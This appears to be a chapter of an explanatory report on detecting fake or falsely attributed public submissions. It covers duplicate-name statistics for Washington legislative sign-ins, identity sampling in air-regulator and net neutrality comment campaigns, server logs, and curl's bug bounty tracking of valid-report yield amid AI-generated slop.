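The supporters tested only the entries against the bill. A computer security blogger applied the same tests to both sides in Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), after downloading all 123,289 House entries the evening before the hearing. The blogger is not neutral, and a later post, *The Signal They Chose to Ignore*, accuses legislators of ignoring the opposition, but anyone can check the method.

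### How many names should repeat by chance

A repeated name is suspicious only if it appears more often than chance would produce. The calculation is the same as in the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday. A group of *n* people contains about *n*²/2 pairs. If there are *N* equally common names, the two people in any pair have the same name with probability 1/*N*, so

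expected repeats ≈ *n*² / 2*N*

Because real names are not equally common, *N* is the effective number of names, the number of equally common names that would produce as many matching pairs as the real mixture does. When *n* is large compared with *N*, the formula overestimates the number of repeats, and a better one is *n* − *N*(1 − e^(−*n*/*N*)).

The blogger's second post, *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, estimates that about 800 of Washington's 7.8 million residents are called John Smith, so a random sample of 110,000 residents would include about 11. Invest in Washington Now reported that some names appeared 50 or 100 times, which is hard to explain by different people sharing a name.

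The total number of duplicates is weaker evidence. If Washington's names were as varied as 200,000 equally common ones, 110,000 honest people who each signed in once would produce up to 25,000 repeats, more than the 22,251 that Invest in Washington Now counted for the House hearing. The true value of *N* (here 200,000) is uncertain, but the form gave no confirmation, so some people probably also submitted it twice. An investigator should start with the few names that recur dozens of times rather than the total.

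The same check shows how unusual the FCC's repeated names are. Hitlin and colleagues found 3,997 comments signed "John Smith". The country has an estimated 32,000 John Smiths, and the docket had one comment for every 15 Americans, so chance alone would produce about 2,100. The 16,983 comments signed "Net Neutrality" don't need this calculation because that isn't a person's name.

### The overnight batch

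The blogger's most striking finding concerned the bill's supporters. Between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. on Friday 20 February, 934 entries in favour arrived, or nearly 190 an hour. They made up 8.4% of all entries in favour, and no two of them had the same name. The blogger estimated from the daytime entries that the supporters' effective number of names was about 7,300, which gives

934² / (2 × 7,300) ≈ 60

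expected repeats. If 60 were the right expectation, a result of zero would be practically impossible. The blogger concluded that somebody had probably compiled a list and removed the duplicates.

The estimate that there are only 7,300 names to draw from is wrong, however, because 9,112 different names had already appeared. The blogger calculated it as *u*²/(2*s* − *u*), where *s* is the number of daytime entries and *u* the number of different names among them. There can't be more names than entries, so this formula can never give a result larger than *u*.

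Rearranging the formula for expected repeats gives a better estimate of *N*, *s*²/(2(*s* − *u*)). The roughly 10,200 daytime entries in favour therefore included nearly 1,100 repeats, which makes *N* about 48,000 and the expected number of overnight repeats about nine.

| Effective number of names | Expected repeats among 934 entries | Chance of no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 7,300 | 60 | Practically zero |
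| 48,000 | 9 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 11% |
| 300,000 | 1.5 | 23% |

Even 48,000 is probably too low, because it assumes that every daytime repeat came from two people with the same name. Some must have come from one person signing in twice, and excluding those would raise *N*. The blogger acknowledges that the finding would fail if *N* were 200,000 to 300,000, but objects that this range is 20 to 30 times the number of supporters who signed in. That comparison is mistaken because *N* depends on how varied names are in the population that supporters come from, not on how many of them signed in. The House list did not contain every supporter either, since the Senate hearing had drawn about 19,000 entries in favour.

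The blogger also examined several nights on each side before singling out this one, and an event with an 11% chance turns up about once in nine tries.

Double sign-ins are also an argument in the blogger's favour. About one daytime entry in ten was a repeat. If most of these came from people who pressed the button again because nothing seemed to happen, 934 honest entries should have included dozens of repeats, whatever the value of *N*. But few repeats would fall within a single night if they came from people who signed in again on another day. The list records times, so an analyst could tell which explanation is right by counting how many daytime repeats arrived within a minute or two of each other. The blogger's second post reports that same-name pairs in quick succession were rarer that night than the hourly rate predicted.

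Together, the hour, the steady rate and the lack of repeats make it more likely than not that somebody entered a cleaned list. The entries would then be coordinated, but not necessarily falsely attributed. A union could have collected its members' names with their consent, removed the duplicates and entered the rest overnight. Some of the entries may also have come from people on night shifts, since Glickman's union represents nurses and long-term care workers.

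The blogger suggests another explanation, a "click farm" of paid workers abroad. GeekWire notes that the sign-in form has a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. Click farms complete such forms by hand for $1 to $3 per thousand, however, so 934 entries would cost less than $3. The low cost makes this explanation possible but is not evidence for it. KVI relays a claim that most entries in favour arrived during waking hours in India. India is 13.5 hours ahead of Washington, so morning there is evening in Washington, when local supporters are also awake.

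### Running every test on both sides

The blogger also checked how many of the 934 overnight names appeared in the daytime entries on the same side. Only 13.6% did. For comparison, the blogger drew 10,000 random samples of the same size from all the supporters' entries. On average, about 86% of the names in a sample also appeared by day, and no sample fell below about 82%.

The test assumes that genuine supporters sign in more than once. Someone who signs in once, at 2 a.m., is not on the daytime list unless another person with the same name is. A random sample of all supporters overlaps with the daytime list because most of them signed in by day. The bill's opponents also failed the test. Over five nights, only 21–25% of their overnight names were also on their daytime list, against an expected 90–94%, so either both sides cheated every night or the expectation was wrong.

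If each person signs in once, the overnight and daytime lists should overlap only where different people share a name. About 19% of the supporters' overnight names should also appear on their daytime list if there are 48,000 effective names, and about 5% if there are 200,000. The observed 13.6% is between the two, so it gives no reason for suspicion. The opponents' overlap should be larger because their daytime list was about ten times as long.

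If the blogger had tested only the supporters' entries, the low overlap would have looked like strong evidence of fraud. The opponents' results showed that honest people could probably fail the test too. Invest in Washington Now made this mistake with the other side, counting duplicates only among the bill's opponents. According to the blogger, removing every repeated name would cut the opponents from roughly 110,000 to 91,000 and the supporters from roughly 10,000 to 9,000, so both sides had many duplicates.

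The bill's supporters also took many repeated names as a sign of fraud, while the blogger took a complete lack of them as one. An analyst who accepts both readings can find fault with almost any list. Choosing a null model for repeated names before looking at either side's list guards against this.

The blogger's main conclusion was that fraud did not create the opponents' lead. After removing names that appeared only overnight, the blogger counted 90,408 opponents and 9,112 supporters. Even if all 22,251 duplicates that Invest in Washington Now reported were false, the opponents would still have a large lead. But the blogger called a participant "legitimate" if their name appeared at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., so a false entry made at noon would pass, and the analysis does not show how many of the 90,408 were real.

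The blogger compares the analysis to a risk-limiting audit, in which election officials check a random sample of paper ballots against the reported result. Sign-ins have no paper ballots to check against, so the nearest equivalent would be to contact a random sample of the people named.

The roughly 100 confirmed impersonations do not help much with an estimate either. They came to light because well-known people and their colleagues noticed the names, so the true number is probably higher. Someone secretly padding the list would have avoided the name of the bill's own co-sponsor, so a prank or an attempt to discredit the list is about as plausible as a serious effort to inflate it.

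The legislature can investigate further than outsiders because it holds the contact details, and perhaps the network addresses, that the public list leaves out. In Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), Berg said on 24 February that the Chief Clerk's Office was investigating and planning improvements to the system. She also said the attorney general's office had been notified. That office told The Spokesman-Review that it does not generally confirm or deny investigations. The Chief Clerk's Office does not appear to have published any findings, so nobody outside the inquiry knows who made the false entries or how many there were.

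Even a total without fake sign-ins would not show what the state's residents think. KUOW describes sign-ins as a better measure of how well interest groups organise their members. The blogger argues that a random sample of 90,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.33%, but concedes that the sign-ins are not a random sample. A larger list does not fix that, because the same kinds of people keep signing up. House Speaker Laurie Jinkins also said that members should focus less on numbers and more on the quality of engagement.

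### When the count itself is wrong

Journalists and advocates often cite the number of comments on a federal rule as a measure of public feeling. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate that number on regulations.gov. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain how in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. When a commenter attached a file, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity. A commenter who answered yes could enter any number from 1 to 999,999, which the site added to the docket's total. The field made sense for a group submitting its members' letters in one file, but nothing stopped a commenter from making up a number.

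Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. They suspected the same cause behind the 500,000 comments that reporters said had been submitted on federal grant rule changes proposed by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The site showed 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted publicly.

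The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September. On 10 September it changed the label to make clear that the total includes unpublished comments. Marcum and Haddad dated both changes by comparing copies of the site's code in the Internet Archive. They do not know whether their earlier post about the flaw prompted the fix.

Their check for inflated totals simply compares the number of comments received with the number posted. They applied it to a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. For most rules, the two numbers were close. One exception was a maintenance order for a single model of Airbus Canada aircraft. Such orders usually draw a handful of comments, but the site showed 656,575 received and four posted. A rule on paying copyright royalties showed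 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated these totals, but they could think of no other explanation.

A gap can also have a harmless cause. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Its proposed rule on which waters federal law protects showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. The comment period stayed open until October, after the fix. The EPA had posted 47 records that each stood for a mass campaign, which probably explain much of the difference. An analyst should therefore look for such records before calling a total false. Following both numbers over time also helps. Marcum and Haddad first suspected that GSA had fixed the flaw when the gap stayed fairly steady on a heavily contested census docket.

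An accurate total can still be hard to interpret, because there is no typical docket to compare it with. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) covers 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets. The average is about 317 comments per docket, but a small number of dockets with very large responses pull it up. Such responses are becoming more frequent, and published comments rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A docket with 100,000 comments is still rare, but its size alone is weak evidence of a campaign. Marcum and Paine also point out that the law on federal rulemaking does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

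GSA did not correct the old totals. In October 2026, the site still showed 496,606 comments received on the OMB proposal. It also showed 1,037,743 on the docket that Marcum and Haddad had used for their test, although the agency had posted 4,477 there. Anyone who uses these totals to measure public interest in past rules will overstate it unless they compare them with the posted comments.

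## Asking the named people and tracing the sender

The dispute over Washington's sign-in list centered on repeated names and odd hours because nobody had published a random check of the people on it. An institution that holds contact details can use identity sampling, in which staff contact a sample of the named submitters and ask whether they sent the submission. Their answers are direct evidence of false attribution.

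### How identity sampling works

Staff first decide which pool they want to learn about, such as all the comments against a rule, and draw names from it at random. If they pick comments that look suspicious, they will find more false ones but won't learn how common these are in the pool. They then show each person the comment filed in their name and ask whether they sent it or allowed someone else to send it. The question has to cover permission because a union member who let the union file a letter may not recognise the wording.

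If *n* people reply and a share *d* of them deny the comment, *d* is the estimated false share, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly

*d* ± 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*)

For example, if 240 of 400 people deny submitting the comments under their names, the estimate is 60%, with an interval of 55% to 65%. Those 400 replies give about as precise an estimate for 20 million comments as for 20,000.

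The formula assumes that people who reply are like people who don't. If only a share *r* of the sample replies, and staff know nothing about the rest, the false share in the sample could be anywhere between

*rd* and *rd* + (1 − *r*)

The lower limit applies if all the non-respondents sent their comments, and the upper limit if none did. The gap between the limits is 1 − *r*, the share who did not reply, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

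### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items draw a handful of comments at most. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

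The agency's cybersecurity team contacted some of the people named on the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* gives the number as 172, and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* gives it as roughly 175. Five people answered, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

Three denials out of five is 60%, but the formula above is unreliable for so few replies. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 95%. If 15% of the emails were false, three or more denials among five replies would occur less than 3% of the time, and if 95% were false, three or fewer would also occur less than 3% of the time.

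Even this wide interval does not account for the 167 people who did not answer. If the five who did told the truth, at least three of the 172 emails were false and at least two were genuine, so between 2% and 99% of the 172 were false.

Assumptions about the majority who didn't reply can narrow this range, but different assumptions give different answers. If genuine senders were twice as likely to reply as people whose names had been misused, because they cared about the rules, each denial should count double and the estimate rises to 75%. If people whose names had been misused were twice as likely to reply, because they were angry, the estimate falls to 43%. Both assumptions are plausible. Many people in either group may also have mistaken an unexpected email from a government cybersecurity team for a scam.

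Sending more emails would not have helped much. At the same reply rate, the agency would have needed to contact about 13,800 people to get 400 replies. If 60% of those had denied sending anything, the confidence interval would have narrowed to 55–65%, but the range allowing for people who did not reply would still have been 2% to 99%. Following up persistently with a small sample works better. Suppose staff drew 200 names, followed up by telephone and post until 150 people had answered, and got 90 denials. The share of false names in the sample would then be between 45% and 70%, or roughly 38% to 76% after allowing for sampling error. That would be enough to tell the board that false names were a large part of the campaign.

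The agency may not have chosen the names at random either. It told Planning Magazine that it contacted people only after it had reviewed the emails' language and metadata and found the emails suspect. If staff chose the most suspicious emails, the replies do not represent the other 20,000. The agency concluded that it had too few replies to judge the whole batch.

### What the campaign's organisers told reporters

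Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink has not disclosed who paid. Klink told the *Los Angeles Times* in a statement that the agency had explained the rules' costs poorly and that CiviClick made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about one person in 25 agreed to send a message.

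It is unclear whether or how the campaign used AI. Clevinger confirmed to Takemura that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages, but denied using them in this campaign. The agency did not conclude that a machine wrote the emails. The headline on the reprinted investigation calls the emails AI-generated, but the article says it is not clear how AI was used.

Other clues are ambiguous. Several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. That happens when a platform sends mail on behalf of people who agreed, though it would be suspicious if each person had written separately. One message thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his staff had drafted. That suggests somebody sent letters without checking them, but a real resident could have signed one.

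Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The board also faced other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action against any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The margin was two votes, so the emails could have decided the outcome, but nobody can show that they did.

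### The Bay Area, North Carolina and Ohio

Similar complaints elsewhere come with even less evidence about scale. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the Common Sense Coalition, a group backed by a business association, used a platform called Speak4 to email the regional air regulator's board members. According to Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that supports stricter rules, the association's members include Chevron and other oil companies. Reporters at the *San Francisco Chronicle* found ten people who had not consented to the emails in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis, called the email a forgery. The ten denials prove that some emails were falsely attributed, but we can't estimate the share unless the reporters also counted the people who confirmed their emails.

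In 2025, two county commissioners in North Carolina received emails supporting a gas pipeline. The commissioners learned that the apparent senders knew nothing about the emails only because they had replied to them. Takemura, citing E&E News, reports that CiviClick was involved in that campaign too.

The Ohio case concerned a proposed solar farm in Morrow County. Before the hearing, Doug Herling, a vice president at the developer, went through the comments opposing the project that the state's power siting board, which approves energy projects, had received. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* that Herling found at least 34 in which people had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. Herling had an obvious interest in the result. This kind of check finds different cases from identity sampling, because comparing names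 with local records can expose an invented resident but not a real one whose name somebody borrowed.

The board rejected the project on 19 March 2026. Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?* reports that the board relied on opposition from the local governments in the project area and their constituents. Canary Media reports that the board acknowledged the apparently fabricated comments but held that substantial opposition existed without them. The 34 false comments would not change that conclusion if the local governments formed their views independently, but the board's reasoning is weaker if those governments were responding to the same comments.

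In California, supporters of the air rules have asked prosecutors to investigate both the South Coast and the Bay Area campaigns. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a reprinted Sierra Club release, reports that 22 state and local officials signed a letter making this request to Attorney General Rob Bonta and four district attorneys. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in spring 2026, and none of these prosecutors appears to have announced one since.

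### What New York's investigators found

New York's attorney general investigated the 2017 net neutrality docket, using subpoenas to legally require groups to hand over documents. The office subpoenaed 14 groups in October 2018. BuzzFeed News' *14 Groups Have Been Subpoenaed Over The Millions Of Anti-Net Neutrality Comments* reports that most of the groups opposed net neutrality, but that some of its best-known supporters also received subpoenas. The office published its report in May 2021.

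The nearly 18 million fake comments it counted came in three main groups:

- More than 8.5 million supported repeal and came from a campaign that Broadband for America, an industry group, had funded with $4.2 million. That is about 50 cents a comment.
- More than 7.7 million opposed repeal and came from one 19-year-old college student, who used automated software and made-up names.
- More than 1.6 million also opposed repeal. Many gave addresses outside the United States, and the office could not find out who sent them.

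Clustering could not show whether the people named had agreed to the comments, so the investigators followed the chain of contractors behind the industry campaign. That campaign, Broadband for America's, used six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. These companies were supposed to recruit supporters mainly through websites that offered rewards, such as gift cards, for personal information. Visitors would see an invitation to oppose net neutrality beside the offers and could agree to have a comment submitted in their name.

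One small advertising firm falsely claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed in this way, when none had, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names and contact details from records stolen by hackers and posted online in 2016, and about 100,000 more from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding the year before. BuzzFeed News identified the firm as LCX Digital and had published similar findings in 2019, so a newsroom without subpoenas had already traced this part of the scheme. Law & Crime reports that the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, appeared on a comment seven years after his death.

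According to Arbel, internal documents also showed that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. The office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. But it criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs.

The penalties therefore fell on the lead generators. Three of them, responsible for some 5.4 million comments, agreed in 2021 to pay a total of $4.4 million: $3.7 million from Fluent, $550,000 from Opt-Intelligence and $150,000 from React2Media. In May 2023 LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay another $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, notes that Colorado reached a separate settlement with Ifficient. New York's six settlements come to about $5 million, or roughly 60 cents for each industry-funded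 fake comment. The three companies that settled in 2021 also had to change how they run future campaigns. This may matter more than the payments, since they had worked on more than 100 other campaigns.

### Checking the surveys against the investigation

Several organisations had surveyed people named in the same docket, so identity sampling can be tested against the investigators' findings, which is rarely possible. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* describes two surveys from December 2017. The *Wall Street Journal* asked 2,757 supposed commenters, and 72% denied sending the comment. Startup Policy Lab emailed a random sample of 450,000 supposed commenters, quoting the comment and asking whether they had submitted it. Among those who replied, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal denied it, but only 4% of the supposed opponents did.

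The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later ran its own survey. In an interview for GAO's *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021), one of its directors, Seto Bagdoyan, said that 24% of respondents in the net neutrality docket denied sending their comment, 63% confirmed sending it, and 13% could not remember. He also gave a rough count of 13 million comments against repeal and 9 million for it. Comparing these totals with the attorney general's figures gives the share of comments on each side that were false.

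| Position on repeal | Comments | Fake, per the investigation | Fake share | Denials in Startup Policy Lab's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 9 million | 8.5 million | 94% | 88% |
| Against | 13 million | 9.3 million | 72% | 4% |

The survey was nearly right about the comments supporting repeal but badly wrong about those opposing it. Most of the fake comments for repeal used the names and addresses of real people, who could reply that they had sent nothing. The student's comments used invented names, and many of the survey's emails to supposed opponents bounced. Invented people could not reply, so their comments dropped out of the survey and the remaining opposing comments looked almost entirely genuine. Staff who run a survey like this should count bounced addresses separately and investigate them, instead of treating them as ordinary non-response.

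The overall denial rate also depends on which side replies more. Techdirt reports that most of Startup Policy Lab's replies came from opponents of repeal. If 88% of people named on comments supporting repeal deny writing them, and 4% of those named on opposing comments do, the total is 24% when the first group makes up about a quarter of respondents and 72% when it makes up about four-fifths. GAO's result and the *Wall Street Journal*'s could therefore both be accurate for the people who answered. Estimates for each side, or each cluster of similar comments, are more useful than one for the whole docket. Jeff Kao, who led the Startup Policy Lab survey as a volunteer, grouped the results by campaign for this reason, but warned on HackerNoon that they were preliminary and came without a full account of the method.

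Removing only the obvious fakes can make the remaining comments more misleading. Eggerton's *BFA Study* reports that a 2017 analysis for Broadband for America excluded 7.75 million comments with fictitious email domains and 1.72 million with unverifiable foreign addresses. The attorney general later gave similar numbers for the student and the untraced group, so these were probably mostly the same comments. The analysis found that 69.9% of the rest, or roughly 8.7 million, favoured repeal. The industry campaign had produced more than 8.5 million fake comments on that side, so nearly all of those 8.7 million could have been fake.

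GAO's wider survey covered rulemakings at ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. GAO emailed more than 10,000 people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Are You Real?*. Depending on the agency, 5% to 30% denied sending their comment and 48% to 87% confirmed sending it. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) gives a margin of error of at most nine percentage points. At eight of the agencies, most comments had no email address, so the results do not cover those comments. The survey suggests that some false attribution occurs even in ordinary rulemakings, so a regulator who finds 5% of denials in a sample has not necessarily found a campaign.

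Agencies have mostly chosen not to ask people whether they sent the comments submitted in their names. They told GAO that they consider a comment's content, not who sent it, and that checking identities would discourage people from commenting. That is a reasonable objection to requiring identification from everyone, but a weaker one to emailing a few hundred people afterwards. Even an email could worry someone who criticised an employer under a borrowed name.

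### Server logs

A server log records network addresses, arrival times and the User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies the sender's browser or program. If 200,000 comments arrive from one address with the same header, a single program probably sent them.

The FCC had such logs for the net neutrality docket. The *New York Times* requested them under the Freedom of Information Act in June 2017 and sued the following year. The FCC argued that releasing the data would invade commenters' privacy, and that writing a program to extract it would be too burdensome and give unreliable results. The court rejected these arguments (Justice Department, *N.Y. Times Co. v. FCC*, 2020). The judge accepted that advertisers could combine network addresses with other data to build intimate profiles, but found that the FCC had not shown how likely this was. Over 99% of the comments in the log concerned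 net neutrality, so the extracted data would include few irrelevant records. The FCC dropped its appeal in September 2020, more than three years after the newspaper's request (Blutstein, *FCC withdraws 2nd Circuit appeal about net neutrality commentators*, 2020).

Logs, like the bursts in the docket, are more useful for finding a sender than for proving fraud. In the South Coast case, staff already knew that the emails came through CiviClick, but they could not determine from network records whether the residents had agreed to them.

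### Cost, speed and certainty

Much of the practical difference between the methods is how quickly they produce results. Only the surveys had produced any by the time the FCC voted to repeal the rules on 14 December 2017, and Startup Policy Lab had released its figures early because of the vote.

| Method | Cost | When results arrived for net neutrality | What it can establish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
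| Identity sampling | Low, though persistent follow-up takes staff time | Days before the vote | Roughly what share of reachable people deny their comments | People who don't reply or don't exist |
| Server logs | Low for the institution, a lawsuit for outsiders | 2020, for the *New York Times* | Whether many submissions came from one source | Whether the people named agreed |
| Subpoenas | High, with years of investigators' work | Report in 2021, last New York settlements in 2023 | Who paid, who supplied the names and whether anyone consented | Senders who leave no documents, as with the 1.6 million untraced comments |

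A regulator with a few weeks before a vote could start by contacting a sample of the named people and checking its own logs, then ask the campaign's organiser for evidence of consent if many people deny submitting comments. CiviClick's account of the South Coast campaign should be easy to test. If residents agreed to send the emails, the company should have records of when it contacted each of them and how they responded. But the lead generators in the net neutrality campaign also reported that people had consented, and investigators found that LCX had fabricated all or nearly all of its consent records in at least three other campaigns, so someone would still have to telephone a random sample of the people in CiviClick's records.

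## Tracking how many submissions prove valid

Contacting the people named on submissions shows whether the names are false, but a submission with a true name can still be worthless. Where submissions are either right or wrong, staff can measure their worth by the yield, the share found valid or useful when checked. Staff check submissions as usual, record each verdict and watch for a fall in the yield. They don't need to know who or what wrote the text, because a report of a security flaw is valid if the flaw is real, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

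### A test for a falling yield

Suppose 15% of the reports sent to a bug bounty programme have historically been valid. If that rate still holds, the chance that 20 reports in a row are all invalid is 0.85^20, or 4%. If the rate has fallen to 5%, the chance is 0.95^20, or 36%. A run of 20 invalid reports is therefore about nine times as likely at the lower rate.

A programme that keeps watching will eventually see such a run by bad luck, however. If *q* is the invalid share, a run of *k* invalid reports first appears, on average, after

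(1 − *q*^*k*) / ((1 − *q*) × *q*^*k*)

reports. For a run of 20, that is 165 reports at a 15% yield and 36 at a 5% yield. Waiting for a longer run produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to reveal a real fall.

Counting consecutive invalid reports also wastes information, because a single valid report resets the count to zero. Staff can instead keep a score that starts at zero and never drops below it. They add one point for every invalid report, subtract ten for every valid one, and investigate when the score reaches 30. They subtract ten because a valid report is three times as likely at a 15% yield as at 5%, and it takes about ten invalid reports to provide equally strong evidence for the 5% yield.

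| Rule for raising the alarm | Average reports until a false alarm, yield still 15% | Average reports until the alarm, yield now 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 invalid reports in a row | 165 | 36 |
| 27 invalid reports in a row | 530 | 60 |
| Score reaches 30 | 527 | 54 |

At two reports a week, 54 reports take half a year to arrive. Wordfence (2026), which runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress software, received 1,718 submissions in March 2026, or about 55 a day. It could run the same test in a day if its staff could check reports that fast.

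The calculations assume that reports are independent. Seven bad reports from one person in a morning are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, so staff should also calculate the yield per sender.

### The curl bug bounty

The best-documented fall in the share of submissions that prove valid happened at curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, opened a bug bounty in 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for such programmes. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, reports rewards from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per flaw.

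The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that by early July the project was averaging two reports a week, of which about 5% were genuine. That is roughly three valid reports out of 54. If 15% of reports were still valid, three or fewer would occur about 3% of the time, so the fall was probably real despite the small sample.

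Stenberg classed only about 20% of the 2025 reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text. About three-quarters were neither valid nor recognisably machine-written, though Stenberg suspected that chatbots had misled many of those senders too. But a filter that removed all recognisable slop would have raised the share of valid reports only from 5% to about 6%.

Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team worked on each report, for 30 minutes to three hours each, so a report took 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Finding one real vulnerability therefore took 10 to 80 person-hours at a 15% yield and 30 to 240 at 5%. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

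One report from May 2025 shows why checking took so long. It described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol, and included set-up instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake.

### Why declarations, bans and shaming failed

That month Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, and threatened to ban anyone who sent slop, heise online's *cURL maintainer* (2025) reports. Anyone who answered yes could expect further questions testing whether they understood the problem, which dishonest reporters could avoid by answering no. According to Brockmeier, the question worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to using AI.

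Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day, and because there were so many senders that removing one made little difference. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes their report as not applicable, but this matters only to people who have built up a reputation.

Stenberg published bad reports and mocked them, which he says deterred some people but not enough. This also risked punishing beginners. In January 2026, one of the people he had mocked complained that he had ruined their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, since he knew them only by an alias, but conceded that the sender might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

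In the same message, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, he described a week that began with seven reports in 16 hours. Some identified real bugs, but none was a vulnerability. At a 15% yield, seven reports would include no valid ones 32% of the time, so this batch was weak evidence of anything. The reports were still a heavy load, and the project had already received twenty that year. By then, Stenberg had drafted the announcement that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of January.

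He rejected the common suggestion of charging an entry fee, partly because handling payments from many countries would create more work. He hoped removing the reward would be enough to deter people who sent unchecked claims, and that the best researchers would keep reporting flaws for free.

### What happened after the payments stopped

Reports fell sharply in February, although curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so some senders may not have found the new form. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub lacked features the team needed, but it did not bring back the rewards.

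The number of reports then rose to about twice the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share recovered to 15–16% (Stenberg 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Almost every report now involved AI, and most were very good. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). On one public holiday, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*).

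The end of payments probably explains little of this recovery. It could have driven away careless senders, but it could not have doubled the number of reports or improved the remaining ones. Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other open-source projects saw the same trend, and 27 said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. The poll was informal, and projects with nothing to report had little reason to answer. Still, many of these projects had not changed their rules when curl did, so better AI tools are the more likely cause.

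The evidence that money caused the flood is also mixed. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member said their project had never paid for reports but had seen them increase by 600%. Stenberg suspects the reward mattered, but says the reason curl suffered more than others is still open to speculation.

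The higher yield did not reduce the curl team's workload. Two reports a week at a 5% yield leave 1.9 invalid ones to reject, while seven a week at 15% leave about six, so the number of invalid reports roughly tripled along with the yield. The valid reports took additional time because somebody had to fix the flaws and write advisories. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 87 in almost seven years of paying for them. An institution should therefore track volume alongside yield, because its staff can be overloaded even when yield is rising.

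### Useful reports that a machine helped to write

In May 2025 Stenberg said that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI. The first one arrived three months later, from Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search for unknown flaws. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of over 200 possible problems, found mostly with the AI code analyser ZeroPath. The curl team merged about 50 fixes from that list, as Stenberg (2025) describes in *A new breed of analyzers*. Rogers then sent 205 more, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent about twenty.

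Some of these findings required knowledge beyond curl's own code. In Telnet, an old protocol for remote login, one particular byte marks the start of a command, and a program must send that byte twice to transmit it as ordinary data. The analyser found that curl did not do this for values supplied by the user, so a server could mistake data for commands. It also found that curl's code for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, never checked that later packets came from the server it had first contacted, so a stranger on the network could have inserted data into a download. Another bug, a small memory leak, had gone unnoticed for over a decade.

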